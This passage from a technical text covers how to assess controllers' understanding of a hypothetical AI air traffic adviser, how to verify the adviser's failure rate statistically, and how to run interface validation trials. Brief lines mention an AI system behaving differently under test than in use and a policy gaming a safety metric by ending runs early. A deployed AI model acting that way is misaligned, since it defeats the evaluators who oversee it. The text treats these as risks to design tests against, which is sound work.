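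Self-ratings take little effort to collect. Baer and colleagues asked participants to rate the explanations and their own understanding. The ratings correlated closely with one another but only weakly, at 0.24 or less, with how well people predicted the AI. In the group with the least accurate highlighting, people predicted 52.5% of the curves correctly, little better than chance, yet 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked. The ratings tracked prediction accuracy better in the group with accurate highlighting, where correlations reached 0.43.

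The airline pilots were also confident. Only eight said they knew little about aircraft automation, although 61% of those asked about the programmed descent gave no acceptable explanation. Captains rated the flight management system as more understandable than first officers did, but explained the events no better. Pilots who considered the system more predictable did give better explanations, so self-ratings carry some information. Instructors should take operators seriously when they admit to being confused, but should not excuse anyone from a test for feeling confident.

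### What reviews say about the methods

In *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026) reviewed 88 studies of what people believe about AI systems. Some tested people's understanding of a specific system, while others explored their general theories about a class of systems. Researchers chose their methods based more on the type of system and the habits of their field than on any theory of mental models, so a report that users had "good mental models" can mean different things in different studies.

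The methods fall into four groups, according to Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a proposal for a workshop planned for 2027:

- interviews and written questions;
- exercises in which people think aloud or teach the system to someone else;
- rating scales and prediction tests;
- drawing and card sorting.

They warn that each method makes its own assumptions about what a mental model is, which makes results hard to compare.

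These methods can still work well together. Interviews are good for uncovering beliefs an assessor would not have thought of. In an example from Sanchez and colleagues, a programmer believes that a coding agent cannot read the files on a project's ignore list, and so may unknowingly send confidential data to another company. Once an interview has revealed such a belief, a prediction question can show how many other users share it.

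### A ten-item test for the air traffic adviser

The following test uses recordings that the controllers have not seen. The assessor pauses each one and asks what the adviser will do next and whether it would be safe to rely on that. A controller earns the points only if both answers are right. The test also assumes that the adviser in the invented example receives no information about storms.

| Item | Situation | What the adviser does | Safe to rely on? | Points |
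|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two aircraft cross; a turn would add 2 miles | Proposes the turn | Yes | 1 |
| 2 | Two aircraft cross; a turn would add 8 miles | Proposes a descent | Yes | 1 |
| 3 | 12 aircraft in flow mode; a shorter route is available | Proposes the shorter route | Yes | 1 |
| 4 | A sixteenth aircraft enters in flow mode | Stops proposing shorter routes | Yes | 1 |
| 5 | A conflict is 12 minutes away and nearer traffic is waiting | Proposes a turn at once | Yes | 1 |
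| 6 | One aircraft overtakes another | Proposes a speed reduction | Yes | 1 |
| 7 | The display shows that an aircraft is too heavy to climb in time | Proposes a turn | Yes | 1 |
| 8 | A storm lies across the shortest turn | Proposes a turn into the storm | No | 3 |
| 9 | A pilot reports a weight 15 tonnes above the adviser's estimate | Proposes a climb that the aircraft cannot make in time | No | 5 |
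| 10 | The controller has cleared a descent by radio but not entered it, and another aircraft is below | Proposes nothing | No | 5 |

An item is worth one point if a wrong prediction would cause only delay or extra miles, three if it would leave the controller looking for another clearance at short notice, and five if it could bring two aircraft too close together. The total is 20 and the pass mark is 16, so anyone who misses a five-point item fails. A controller who considers every proposal safe gets at most 7 points, and one who considers every proposal unsafe gets at most 13, so both fail.

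Suppose Ana misses items 4 and 6, and Ben misses items 9 and 10. Both answer 8 of the 10 items correctly, but Ana scores 18 points and passes, while Ben scores 10 and fails. On a real shift, Ana might wonder why the shortcuts have stopped. Ben might clear a descent, forget to enter it, and take the empty screen to mean there is nothing below.

The assessor should also try the items on controllers who have never used the adviser. If nearly all of them get item 1 right, it measures knowledge of air traffic control and little of what the course taught, and the assessor could replace it with a harder routine case. The five-point items should stay even if most of these controllers get them right, because getting one wrong is dangerous whatever the reason.

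Two five-point items are too few to decide someone's licence to use the system. A controller who understands 70% of such situations has a 49% chance of getting both right (0.7 × 0.7). With six critical items, the chance of getting them all right falls to 12%, but a controller who understands 95% of such situations would also fail about a quarter of the time. Allowing one retest on six new recordings raises the first controller's chance of passing to 22% and the second's to 93%. These figures assume that the items are independent, which is optimistic if several of them test the same misunderstanding.

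The adviser is wrong in three of the ten recordings, far more often than it should be in use, so the score does not estimate how often its errors will surprise a controller at work.

### From a quiet room to a busy sector

An air traffic controller who fails a quiet-room test of how well she understands her AI adviser is unlikely to do better with 15 aircraft on her screen. Passing is weaker evidence of how well she will understand it while working, because the assessor has paused the traffic and told her when to think about the adviser.

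Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, studied 234 surprises that airline crews had reported to NASA. They concluded that pilots need to know four things about each automation mode: what it controls, where it gets data about the aircraft, where it gets its targets, and what it does once it reaches them. But they warn that "having this knowledge is not sufficient", because pilots must also find the current information during the flight, pay attention to it, read it correctly and combine it with what they know. A written test leaves much of this untested because the questions give pilots information they would have to find and notice for themselves in flight.

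Surprises also tend to come when operators are busy. In the same reports, 55% of the surprises happened during arrival and approach and 13% during cruise. Air traffic control noticed 63% of the course deviations before the pilots did, although deviations that a controller spots may be more likely to be reported. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) found that people operating unmanned vehicles lost about 20% of their measured situation awareness as their workload rose.

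The evidence on whether understanding a system improves how people act when using it is mixed. Rismani and colleagues cite research on adaptive cruise control in which drivers who understood its logic were better at overriding unsafe behaviour than drivers who knew only how to operate it. Their own experiment with the writing assistant suggests that understanding does not bring such a benefit. Neither involved controllers or pilots, so an organisation that relies on a prediction test should check whether understanding improves its own operators' actions.

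An instructor can repeat the critical items in a simulator, in heavy traffic and without warning, and record whether each controller acts in time. Suppose 18 of 20 controllers answer item 10 correctly in the classroom, but only 11 notice the conflict the adviser missed in the simulator before the aircraft get too close. Most of those who didn't notice it already knew that the adviser ignores clearances nobody has entered, so another lesson would probably not help them much, but the "planning on level flight" label might. If only 11 had answered correctly in the classroom, the instructor would have good reason to start with the lesson.

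## Judging an AI system by demonstrations of its behaviour

Controllers who understand the air traffic adviser can catch some of its errors, but the organisation that buys it also needs to know how many errors it will make. The usual evidence is an acceptance demonstration, in which the adviser handles a set of conflicts and assessors compare the results with a requirement. The strength of that evidence depends on how many conflicts were included and how the assessors chose them. They can sample traffic at random to estimate a failure rate, or pick a few cases that a bad system would probably get wrong. They can also use an examination designed for human controllers, as a British team did in 2025.

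### Four ways to verify a requirement

Verification means confirming that a product meets its specified requirements. NASA's guidance for engineers lists four methods:

| Method | What engineers do | Example for the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Examine the product, its drawings or its records | Read the written rules for the two modes |
| Analysis | Predict performance with mathematics, models or simulation | Model-check the switch between modes |
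| Demonstration | Show that the product achieves a requirement in use, without collecting detailed data | Let it handle an hour of simulated traffic while the customer watches |
| Test | Use the product under controlled conditions and collect detailed data | Run it on 500 recorded conflicts and measure the separation in each |

An acceptance demonstration can be either of the last two, depending on how much data the assessors collect. NASA allows a demonstration to be a single event, such as a test pilot flying an aircraft at the limits of its performance. One success proves that the aircraft can fly at those limits. But assessors need to know how often the adviser fails, and they can learn little about that from one hour of good performance.

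A learned policy has no written rules for engineers to check, so a safe proposal in one conflict doesn't establish that its proposal in a similar conflict will be safe. Assessors have to rely more on observed performance, and on statistics to estimate how far the policy can be trusted.

NASA verifies a design once, then runs a smaller set of acceptance checks on each unit to catch manufacturing faults. Copies of an AI system's policy are identical, so only the design is in doubt, and a retrained policy is a new design.

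### The bound from runs without failure

Let p be the adviser's true failure rate, meaning the share of conflicts in which it proposes something unsafe or misses the conflict altogether. It handles each conflict safely with probability 1 − p. If the conflicts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n of them is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below some limit, assessors need enough runs that a system exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of getting through without a failure:

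(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 5%, n is 58.4, so the assessors need 59 clean runs. When p is small, n is close to 3 ÷ p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

If the adviser proposes a safe clearance in all 500 conflicts in an acceptance run, the result is evidence that its failure rate is below about 0.6%.

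"95% confidence" means that a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains. The figure is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the system is good enough. If a supplier submits 20 versions of a policy, each of which fails in 5% of conflicts, about one of them will pass a 59-run test by luck. Assessors should therefore ask how many versions the supplier has already tried.

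Good systems can also fail the test. An adviser with a true failure rate of 1%, a fifth of the 5% limit, has a 45% chance of at least one failure in 59 runs. Assessors can instead allow one failure in 93 runs, which gives the same protection against a bad system, and this adviser would pass 76% of the time. But they have to choose the rule beforehand. If they plan 59 runs and extend the test to 93 only after seeing a failure, a system with a 5% failure rate has a 7.5% chance of passing. If the supplier corrects the policy after a failure, assessors have to restart the count, because the earlier runs belong to a different version.

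### Independent and representative runs

The formula assumes that each run is drawn independently from the conditions the system will meet. Suppose the 500 conflicts are ten conflicts replayed 50 times each. If the policy always responds the same way to the same input, the replays add no information, and the assessors have only ten results, which support only a failure rate below 26%. Five hundred different conflicts from one calm day are better, but they share the same wind and many of the same aircraft.

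*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for buyers who receive a policy as a sealed program or a remote service, and can only send it situations and observe its actions. The procedure restarts the simulator from a new random state for each run and redraws all the random disturbances. It counts a run as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds its safety limit. If only safety violations counted, a policy could look safe by ending every run early, just as an adviser could by never proposing anything.

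They then repeat the runs with increasing errors in what the policy observes and in how its actions take effect. They certify the policy only for the levels of error at which the upper bound on its failure rate meets the requirement. This is more informative than a single figure for ideal conditions, but it doesn't cover kinds of error that nobody simulated. Testing many conditions also gives the policy many chances to pass by luck. If its failure rate is just above the limit at 100 levels of error and the assessors test each at 90% confidence, it may pass at as many as ten.

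A random sample contains few rare conflicts, so it can hide a serious weakness. Suppose one in 100 conflicts involves overtaking, and the adviser fails in 30% of those and in no others. Its overall failure rate is 0.3%, and it has a 22% chance of handling 500 random conflicts without a failure. The claim that it fails in under 0.6% of conflicts would be true, but it would be dangerous for a controller to rely on it for overtaking aircraft. Assessors need 59 overtaking conflicts to rule out a 5% failure rate in them, and a random sample would need about 5,900 conflicts to include that many. It is quicker to collect the 59 directly and report the result separately.

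### Failure rates too low to test

Designers of life-critical systems have often aimed for a chance of failure of about one in a billion over a flight of several hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to check this by running the system. At one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, a single system would run for 1.1 million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years. Littlewood similarly concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

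Butler and Finelli recognised an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly and that engineers can test much faster than real time. The adviser may be such a system. To show that it fails in fewer than one conflict in ten million, assessors would need about 30 million simulated conflicts without a failure. If a computer can simulate one in ten seconds, 1,000 computers would finish in three and a half days. It is harder to establish that the simulated conflicts resemble real ones closely enough. A simulator that leaves out late data entry, for example, can run 30 million conflicts without showing what the adviser does when a clearance is missing. Somebody also has to decide whether each proposal was safe, and instructors can't review 30 million of them.

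Other evidence can reduce the amount of testing needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines sampling with proof. If engineers can prove that a program works in all but a fraction w of cases, and it fails in a fraction q of those remaining cases, its overall failure rate is w × q. With a proof covering 99.9% of cases, an overall limit of one failure in a billion becomes a limit of one in a million among the remaining cases. Showing that the program meets this limit takes about 3 million runs without a failure, rather than 3 billion.

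Engineers can rarely prove much about a learned policy, but they may be able to verify a simpler safety system around it. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a monitor that brings a self-driving car to a safe stop, and show how to combine prior confidence in such a design with road tests. Suppose an assessor is already 90% confident that a car is 100 times less likely per mile to be in a fatal accident than the average US driver was in 2013. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, 69 million miles without a death would make the assessor 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as that driver. The standard calculation, which uses no prior evidence, requires 275 million miles.

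The saving depends on the 90% being justified and on no deaths occurring. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) includes one comparison that assumes 43 deaths, and there the method needed 10 to 20 times more miles than the alternatives. A monitor could recalculate the separation before each of the adviser's proposals appears, but if it used the same wrong weight estimate, it would approve the same impossible climb.

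### A driver's test for AI systems

Driving examiners ask for a few manoeuvres that are hard to do well without knowing how to drive, rather than watching a year of ordinary driving. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) looked for a similar "driver's test" that could establish from a few questions whether a robot acts on a person's priorities.

They start with the tester's own reward function, and call a robot's policy ε-value aligned if this holds in every situation s:

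V\*(s) − V′(s) ≤ ε

V\*(s) is the highest total reward that any policy could expect from state s, and V′(s) is the total that the robot's policy would expect, both scored by the tester's reward function. An aligned robot's regret, the difference between these two values, is at most ε from every starting state. Alignment is exact when ε is zero. The goal is to find the smallest set of questions that keeps the risks of passing a misaligned robot and failing an aligned one below chosen limits.

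An exact test is possible if the robot always acts optimally for its own reward function, and if that function and the tester's are both weighted sums of the same known features. For every situation, the tester compares each best action with each worse one and subtracts their expected feature totals. Each comparison gives a half-space constraint on the robot's weights, like those in the delivery-robot lessons. The robot passes if its weights satisfy every constraint.

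For example, the robot in those lessons took a two-action detour around mud but refused a four-action one. A tester who wants the same behaviour would include these two constraints:

−w(mud) + 2w(action) > 0

w(mud) − 4w(action) > 0

A robot with weights of −3.5 for mud and −1 for each action scores 1.5 and 0.5 on the two tests, so it passes both, even if the tester's own weight for mud is −3. A robot with a weight of −5 for mud and the same weight for actions scores 3 and −1. It fails the second test because it would take the long detour. Both scores must be greater than zero because a robot that scores exactly zero on a test is indifferent between the two routes and might take the wrong one. A robot whose weights are all zero is indifferent between all options, so it could do anything.

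The tester can ask the robot for its weights directly, or work them out from the rewards it assigns to a few situations. The tester can also work them out by asking which of two routes the robot prefers. In a small grid world with an island, two such questions were enough: whether the robot would rather reach the goal than keep walking, and whether it would rather walk on land than enter the water.

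This test would check the adviser's reward function rather than its policy. If the supplier handed over the reward function, its weights might satisfy every constraint, but the adviser could still propose unsafe clearances because its policy may not maximise that function.

### Testing actions instead of weights

An assessor who can see only the adviser's proposals is in a weaker position. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment if the policy may choose at random. For example, a policy that picks the right action 95% of the time in some situation has a 60% chance of doing so ten times in a row. If a policy always gives the same answer to the same input, an assessor could in principle try every input once, but air traffic has far too many possible inputs.

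Brown and colleagues therefore tried three shortcuts for choosing which situations to ask about. The first uses Huang and colleagues' critical states, where the best action is worth much more than the average action. The second takes demonstrations that a machine-teaching program would use to teach the tester's reward function, hides the actions and has the robot supply them. The third uses the situations behind the constraints in the exact test. In random grid worlds, the demonstrations with hidden actions gave the most accurate test. The constraint method used fewer questions but passed more misaligned robots. Critical states needed the most questions, many of them redundant.

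The shortcut tests should not fail an aligned robot, but any of them can pass a misaligned one, which is the more dangerous mistake in safety-critical work.

Brown and colleagues also tested a version for testers who cannot write down their reward function. The person chooses between pairs of driving manoeuvres, and a program estimates what they value and keeps the most useful pairs as the test. With a simulated person, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them used only six questions. With real preferences, accuracy peaked at 72%, on a set chosen so that guessing would get about half right. The researchers supplied these preferences themselves and judged whether each robot was aligned by looking at a sample of its driving, a procedure they call "unjustified". The result suggests that the approach can work with real people, but its accuracy is far too low to justify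 accepting a safety-critical system.

If the 59 random runs represent real use, they support a claim about the failure rate without any assumption about how the policy works. Correct answers to the six chosen questions support a conclusion about untested situations only if the same reward function governs the robot's behaviour there. A wrong answer counts against the system without that assumption, because an unsafe proposal is unsafe however the assessor found the case. It makes sense to test the adviser on chosen cases first, because the assessor can reject a bad version within an hour, and to run a random sample only if it passes.

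### An air traffic control examination for AI agents

Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, gave AI agents an examination based on one for trainee controllers. The team came from the UK air traffic service NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. NATS trainees begin with a five-month course that follows requirements from the UK regulator and includes about 30 practice exercises in a simulated sector. The team spent a year adapting the course for machines and held 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to decide what to include.

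Each agent controlled traffic alone in three 30-minute exercises that the developers had not seen. An instructor watched each exercise, wrote a report and graded the agent's skills on a four-point scale. A certified assessor then read the reports and judged each skill satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The assessment has no fixed pass mark, but a candidate must be satisfactory in every skill. A small isolated error is unlikely to fail a candidate, though a repeated flaw in technique may.

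The team examined two prototypes. Hawk follows rules based largely on interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for good routes with an optimisation algorithm. Neither is a learned component, so the results do not show how well a trained policy would perform.

| Skill | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
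| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Both agents failed on safety, although the assessors' comments recorded no loss of separation. Trainees learn to issue clearances that keep aircraft apart even if the controller gives no further instructions. Climbing an aircraft to a level 1,000 feet below another meets this standard, but relying on a prediction that two aircraft at the same level will pass six miles apart may not, because the wind could change or a pilot could respond slowly. The comments on Hawk listed six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe clearance.

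Counting collisions or close approaches would not have revealed any of this. By the zero-failure formula, three exercises without a failure support only the conclusion that the failure rate is below 63% per exercise. The instructors learned much more from the same 90 minutes because they also judged how the agent kept aircraft apart.

Their judgements vary, however. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recorded exercises, some by trainees and some by agents. Two measures of agreement came to 0.59 and 0.64, where 1 would mean that the instructors ranked the runs identically. This is closer to moderate agreement than to the strong agreement Carvell and colleagues describe, and a single instructor's grade could easily have been different. The instructors graded agents about as consistently as they graded people.

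Hawk's improvement is also hard to interpret. Its developers revised it in response to the assessor's comments, including one about aircraft that missed their agreed exit levels. The paper describes only three examination exercises, so the second round probably reused them. New exercises would show whether Hawk had become better at planning in general.

### Does an examination for people find an AI's failures?

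An examination for trainees can be short because instructors know how people go wrong and will have more chances to notice mistakes in later training. A trainee who separates crossing aircraft properly in three exercises will probably do so in a fourth, but this is much less certain for a learned policy. A 10% change in an aircraft's estimated weight can switch the policy's output from a descent to a turn, and no examiner would think to check a human candidate for that weakness.

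The machine version of the examination also leaves out some conditions in which an AI is likely to fail. The agents send clearances directly to the simulator, which updates the flight records automatically, so the adviser could not make its most dangerous error, which is missing a conflict because the controller has not entered a clearance. The team also left out radio communication and human factors, and can switch off the wind for agents that cannot handle it. These choices are reasonable for comparing prototypes, but an agent could pass and still be unsafe when data is late or missing. An AI system may also behave differently under test than in use.

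The simulator also limits the conclusions. The team compared the simulator's flight paths with those from the training college's simulators and found average horizontal errors of about a quarter of a nautical mile or less. In one exercise, about 8% of aircraft were off by more than 2.5 nautical miles or 500 feet, and the team checked those by hand. This accuracy is probably enough for an examination but far from enough to support a failure rate of one in ten million, especially since the team compared its simulator with other simulators, not with real aircraft.

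An examination for the adviser could still use instructors, but add cases that would be pointless in a test of people. Assessors could repeat an exercise with one weight changed, delay some of the entries, or enter a plainly wrong altitude. They could also set many more exercises than a trainee could sit. An instructor could watch 59 half-hour exercises in about 30 hours, which is reasonable for a system that will advise controllers every day, but somebody would first have to write 59 exercises that the developers have never seen.

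## Running a validation trial of the interface

The examination for AI agents left out the controller, although she is the person who has to notice when the adviser misses a conflict. A validation trial includes her because it tests the users and the interface together. Nuclear power, medicine and the car industry each have their own version of this trial. The versions are similar but differ on what counts as a failure.

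### Failure in three industries

*Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012), which engineers usually call NUREG-0711, sets out the criteria that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses to review control-room designs. Its main test is **integrated system validation**, in which crews work through simulator scenarios to show that the equipment, software, procedures and people can together run the plant safely. Before that, the company applying for a licence checks that the interface provides every alarm, reading and control the tasks require, and corrects any significant problems.

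The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks medical device manufacturers to show that the intended users can operate the final design without serious errors. Its main guidance on this dates from 2016. Many other regulators accept IEC 62366-1, an international standard that the consultancy Emergo by UL (2023) describes as a general blueprint for usability engineering. Manufacturers often call the final test "summative usability testing", but the FDA warns that some definitions of that term omit essential parts of what it expects.

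Car makers test **controllability**, which is whether an ordinary driver can prevent harm when the automation fails or reaches its limits. Three research projects called RESPONSE, which ran from 1998 to 2008, produced a code of practice for driver-assistance systems. Technical limits and liability issues had delayed those systems, according to the *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (2022) from EUCAR, a European car industry research body. L3Pilot, a later European project, wrote a successor code for automated driving. Its *Draft and results from pilot application of draft CoP* covers mode awareness, trust and misuse as well as controllability.

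| | Nuclear control room | Medical device | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Licensed operators, in crews of minimum, normal and maximum size | At least 15 people from each distinct group of users | Ordinary drivers, often about 20 |
| What counts as a failure | A result that misses a criterion marked pass/fail | An error or difficulty that could cause serious harm and that a better design could prevent | A driver who does not keep the car within the limits set for the test |
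| What follows | The company resolves the problem before the design is accepted | The manufacturer finds the cause, changes the design and retests | The car maker compares the share of drivers who succeeded with the share it needs |

Suppose 19 of 20 participants handle a fault without error, and the other presses the wrong button but corrects the mistake in time. A car maker would probably count 20 successes. The FDA would call the mistake a close call and expect the manufacturer to find out what caused it. Under the NRC's approach, the result depends on the criterion the company wrote, though assessors would record the error either way. A team testing an AI adviser can combine these approaches by setting firm pass criteria and investigating every close call.

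### Define the users and the critical tasks

The FDA treats groups of users as distinct if they perform different tasks, or if they differ in ways likely to affect how they use the device. Nurses and patients who use the same device are therefore separate groups, and each needs at least 15 participants. If supervisors set the air traffic adviser's mode and controllers act on its proposals, a trial that follows this rule needs at least 30 participants.

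A critical task is one in which an error could cause serious harm. The expectation table already identifies the main ones for the adviser, such as noticing a conflict that the adviser has missed because nobody entered a descent. Choosing a slightly longer route is not critical.

Assessors cannot observe every critical task. The FDA gives the example of knowing never to use a certain device in an oxygen-rich environment, which would be hard to stage convincingly. It recommends asking about such knowledge with open, neutral questions. For example, an assessor could ask a controller what information the adviser uses to plan around a storm, without revealing that it uses none.

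### Choose the scenarios

The NRC wants scenarios to vary in the condition of the plant, the tasks the crew must perform, and circumstances that make mistakes more likely, such as fatigue, noise, and a sudden rush of signals after a quiet period. Plant conditions include failed sensors and automation, and the loss of alarms, displays or computerised procedures. Some scenarios should provoke errors to show whether people can recover from them.

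A good scenario may have no obvious solution in the procedures. In one type of reactor, for example, a broken tube can let radioactive water into a part of the plant that should be clean. Radiation monitors normally detect the leak. If the monitors have failed, the crew has to work out the cause from slight changes in pressure and water level, each of which could have another explanation. The NRC uses this case to illustrate a task that requires knowledge of the plant as well as the ability to follow a procedure.

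It also warns companies against using too many scenarios that are easy to run, familiar, or certain to end well. A rare situation still belongs in the trial if an error in it could cause serious harm.

New equipment in an old control room needs its own trial scenarios. Habits from the old interface can interfere with use of the new one, and displays that no longer work can distract people if left in place. If controllers already had a conflict alarm before the adviser was introduced, the trial should include a case in which the alarm and the adviser disagree.

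### Set the pass criteria

The NRC asks the company to state which measures decide whether the design passes and which only help explain the results. The criterion for a measure can come from an engineering requirement, a system already considered acceptable, results from several earlier systems, or expert judgement. The FDA also wants manufacturers to define success for every task beforehand, but it sets no acceptable number of errors. It counts speed only if speed matters to the patient, as with a defibrillator.

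Criteria for the invented adviser might look like this:

| Scenario | What happens | The controller passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Missing entry | She clears a descent by radio, another call interrupts her before she enters it, and the adviser misses a conflict | She acts at least 60 seconds before the aircraft would come too close |
| Wrong weight | The adviser proposes a climb that the aircraft cannot make in time | She rejects it, or corrects it and keeps the aircraft apart |
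| Frozen display | Old proposals stay on the screen as the traffic changes | She stops using them within 30 seconds |
| Total failure | The adviser stops working with 15 aircraft in the sector | She keeps all aircraft apart without it |
| Ordinary traffic | Nothing fails | She keeps all aircraft apart and issues no unsafe clearance |

The 60- and 30-second limits are invented. A real team would calculate its limits from how quickly aircraft converge and how long pilots take to respond. It could also record workload and situation awareness to help explain why a controller failed. The NRC prefers measures that disturb the work as little as possible, so questions asked while the simulation is frozen are better kept for separate runs.

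### Recruit and train the participants

Trial participants should resemble the people who will use the system. For a control room, the NRC asks for licensed operators rather than engineers or training staff, with a realistic range of age, experience and qualifications. It excludes members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations, and crews chosen because they perform well. The FDA also excludes the manufacturer's employees, except in rare cases where they are the only users.

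Training in the trial should match what users will receive in practice. The NRC wants participants to practise until their performance is stable, but not on the scenarios used in the trial. The FDA wants some time to pass between training and testing because people forget. An hour may be enough for some devices, while others need a day or more. If controllers will have one afternoon of training and first use the adviser the following Monday, testing them straight after training would make the training look more effective than it is.

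### Run the complete system

The simulator should include the whole interface, even parts that no scenario requires, because a nearby display or button can affect how people use the one being tested. Information should also arrive with the same delays as in real use. The adviser's simulator would therefore need the usual radio traffic, the older conflict alarm and realistic delays in the radar data.

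The NRC requires a validation team whose members have never worked on the design. It recommends a pilot run, with people who will not take part in the trial, to find faults in the scenarios and measurements. The team prepares scripts for staff who play people outside the control room, so that one crew doesn't get a hint that another misses. The team gives each crew a similar mix of scenarios, because with only a few crews, random assignment could easily give one of them most of the hard cases. It also varies the order of the scenarios.

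Participants should work as they normally would. The FDA does not allow manufacturers to ask people to think aloud during a validation test, although this is useful earlier in design. Instructions can be available if users would normally have them, but nobody should tell participants to read them.

### Analyse errors and close calls

After the session, an interviewer asks each participant about every error and close call. People sometimes make an error without noticing it, and sometimes perform perfectly but describe a display that nearly misled them. The FDA therefore uses interviews only alongside observation.

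In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, three participants start flushing an infusion line before disconnecting it from the patient. They explain that the options on the screen confused them, and two other participants who made no error mention the same problem. The manufacturer redesigns the screen, and nobody makes the error in the next test.

Redesign does not solve every problem. In another example, people skip the disinfectant wipe before taking a blood sample, although they have read the warning and know the risk. The FDA would accept the remaining risk because changing the device would probably not change the habit and the benefits outweigh the risk of infection. It also accepts that unrealistic test conditions cause some errors, but a manufacturer that attributes many errors to them may need to repeat the trial under more realistic conditions.

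The NRC asks companies to consider how problems add up. A small mode label and a slow screen may each be tolerable, but together they could delay a controller too long. One badly labelled control can also be a sign that others are badly labelled.

### Correct and retest

To satisfy the FDA, a manufacturer that finds a serious error has to test whether its fix works and whether the fix creates new problems. Promising more training, clearer instructions or a fix in the next version is not enough. The retest can be limited to the parts of the interface that the fix affects.

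Suppose 4 of 15 controllers miss the conflict caused by the missing entry. The designers add the label "planning on level flight", and 15 new controllers all notice the conflict. If the true error rate were still 4 in 15, there would be only a 1% chance of all 15 noticing it, so the label has probably helped.

The same clean retest would be much less convincing if only one of the first 15 controllers had missed the conflict. If the error rate stayed at 1 in 15, a group of 15 would still have a 36% chance of making no errors. The interview with that one controller may be better evidence than the count. The label addresses her mistake if she says she thought the adviser knew about the descent, but probably not if she was talking to another pilot and never looked at the aircraft.

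The NRC's criteria describe how to run and review a validation but include no results from actual plants, so they cannot show how often this procedure catches a dangerous design. Skraaning and Jamieson's experiments with licensed nuclear crews do not show this either, because they compared displays instead of judging a finished control room against pass criteria.

### What 15 or 20 participants can show

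If a share p of users would make an error in some situation, the chance that at least one of n participants makes it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For an error that affects one user in ten, 15 participants give 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 0.79.

| Users who would make the error | Chance of seeing it with 15 participants | Participants needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 99% | 11 |
| 1 in 10 | 79% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 299 |
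| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 2,995 |

The trial therefore has about a one in five chance of missing an error that affects a tenth of all users. If none of the 15 people shows the error, the true error rate could still be up to 18% at 95% confidence, by the zero-failure formula used for the adviser's acceptance run.

If 20 of 20 drivers control a fault, the same formula gives a lower bound of 86% on the true success rate, so up to one driver in seven might still fail. If only 19 succeed, the lower bound falls to about 78%.

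The FDA bases its minimum of 15 participants on a 2003 study by Laura Faulkner, who tested software with 60 people of varying experience. Samples of 15 found an average of 97% of the known problems, and the worst sample found 90%. Samples of 30 raised the average by less than 2 percentage points. However, these percentages leave out any problem that none of the 60 people had, and a problem that affects one user in 100 has a 55% chance of not appearing in a group that size.

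The FDA calls 15 people a practical minimum for finding faults in a design. It does not claim that the number is statistically correct, and it points out that people differ in how likely they are to encounter a problem. Using 15 this way is reasonable, but a test in which 15 people make no errors does not prove that the error rate is low.

A crew counts as one result, however many people are in it, because its members influence one another. If six control-room crews all handle an emergency correctly, that is only enough evidence to claim a success rate of at least about 61%. In its chapter on validation, the NRC sets no minimum number of crews, but it asks companies to explain the statistical and logical basis for their conclusions and to allow a margin for error.

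An error can be rare because the situation is rare or because few people make it. A trial is good at finding errors in rare situations, because the team can stage those situations. A controller may forget to enter a descent only a few times a year, but all 15 participants can face that situation in one week. If 30% of controllers would then miss the conflict, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one participant will miss it. An error that one controller in 500 makes during ordinary work will probably not appear, and adding a few more participants will hardly help. The designers have to use analysis to look for it and make the system tolerate it.

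### How a trial can mislead

Participants in a safety trial expect something to go wrong, so they probably check the AI more carefully than they would on a normal shift. They may also try to give the result they think the testers want, or perform better because someone is watching. The team can brief them neutrally, include long uneventful sessions and vary when faults occur. It should also report each person's first fault separately, because people are more alert afterwards. A trial with 20 drivers, for example, can measure only 20 responses to a first fault, however many faults it includes. Even with these precautions, reaction times will probably be faster than they would be at work.

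Designers tend to choose scenarios that they have already thought about. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS, for example, did not include a faulty sensor. An independent team should draw the scenarios from incident reports, the search for surprises and the experience of operators who did not help design the system. The team should not show the final scenarios to the developers, who might otherwise adjust the system to pass them.

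Trial crews can be unusually skilled, especially if managers choose them or enthusiasts volunteer. Suppose 5% of instructors but 25% of ordinary controllers would accept the impossible climb. A trial with 15 instructors has a 54% chance of revealing the problem, compared with 99% for one with 15 ordinary controllers. The remedy is to draw participants from the staff roster, include newer controllers and run some scenarios with the fewest people allowed on duty.

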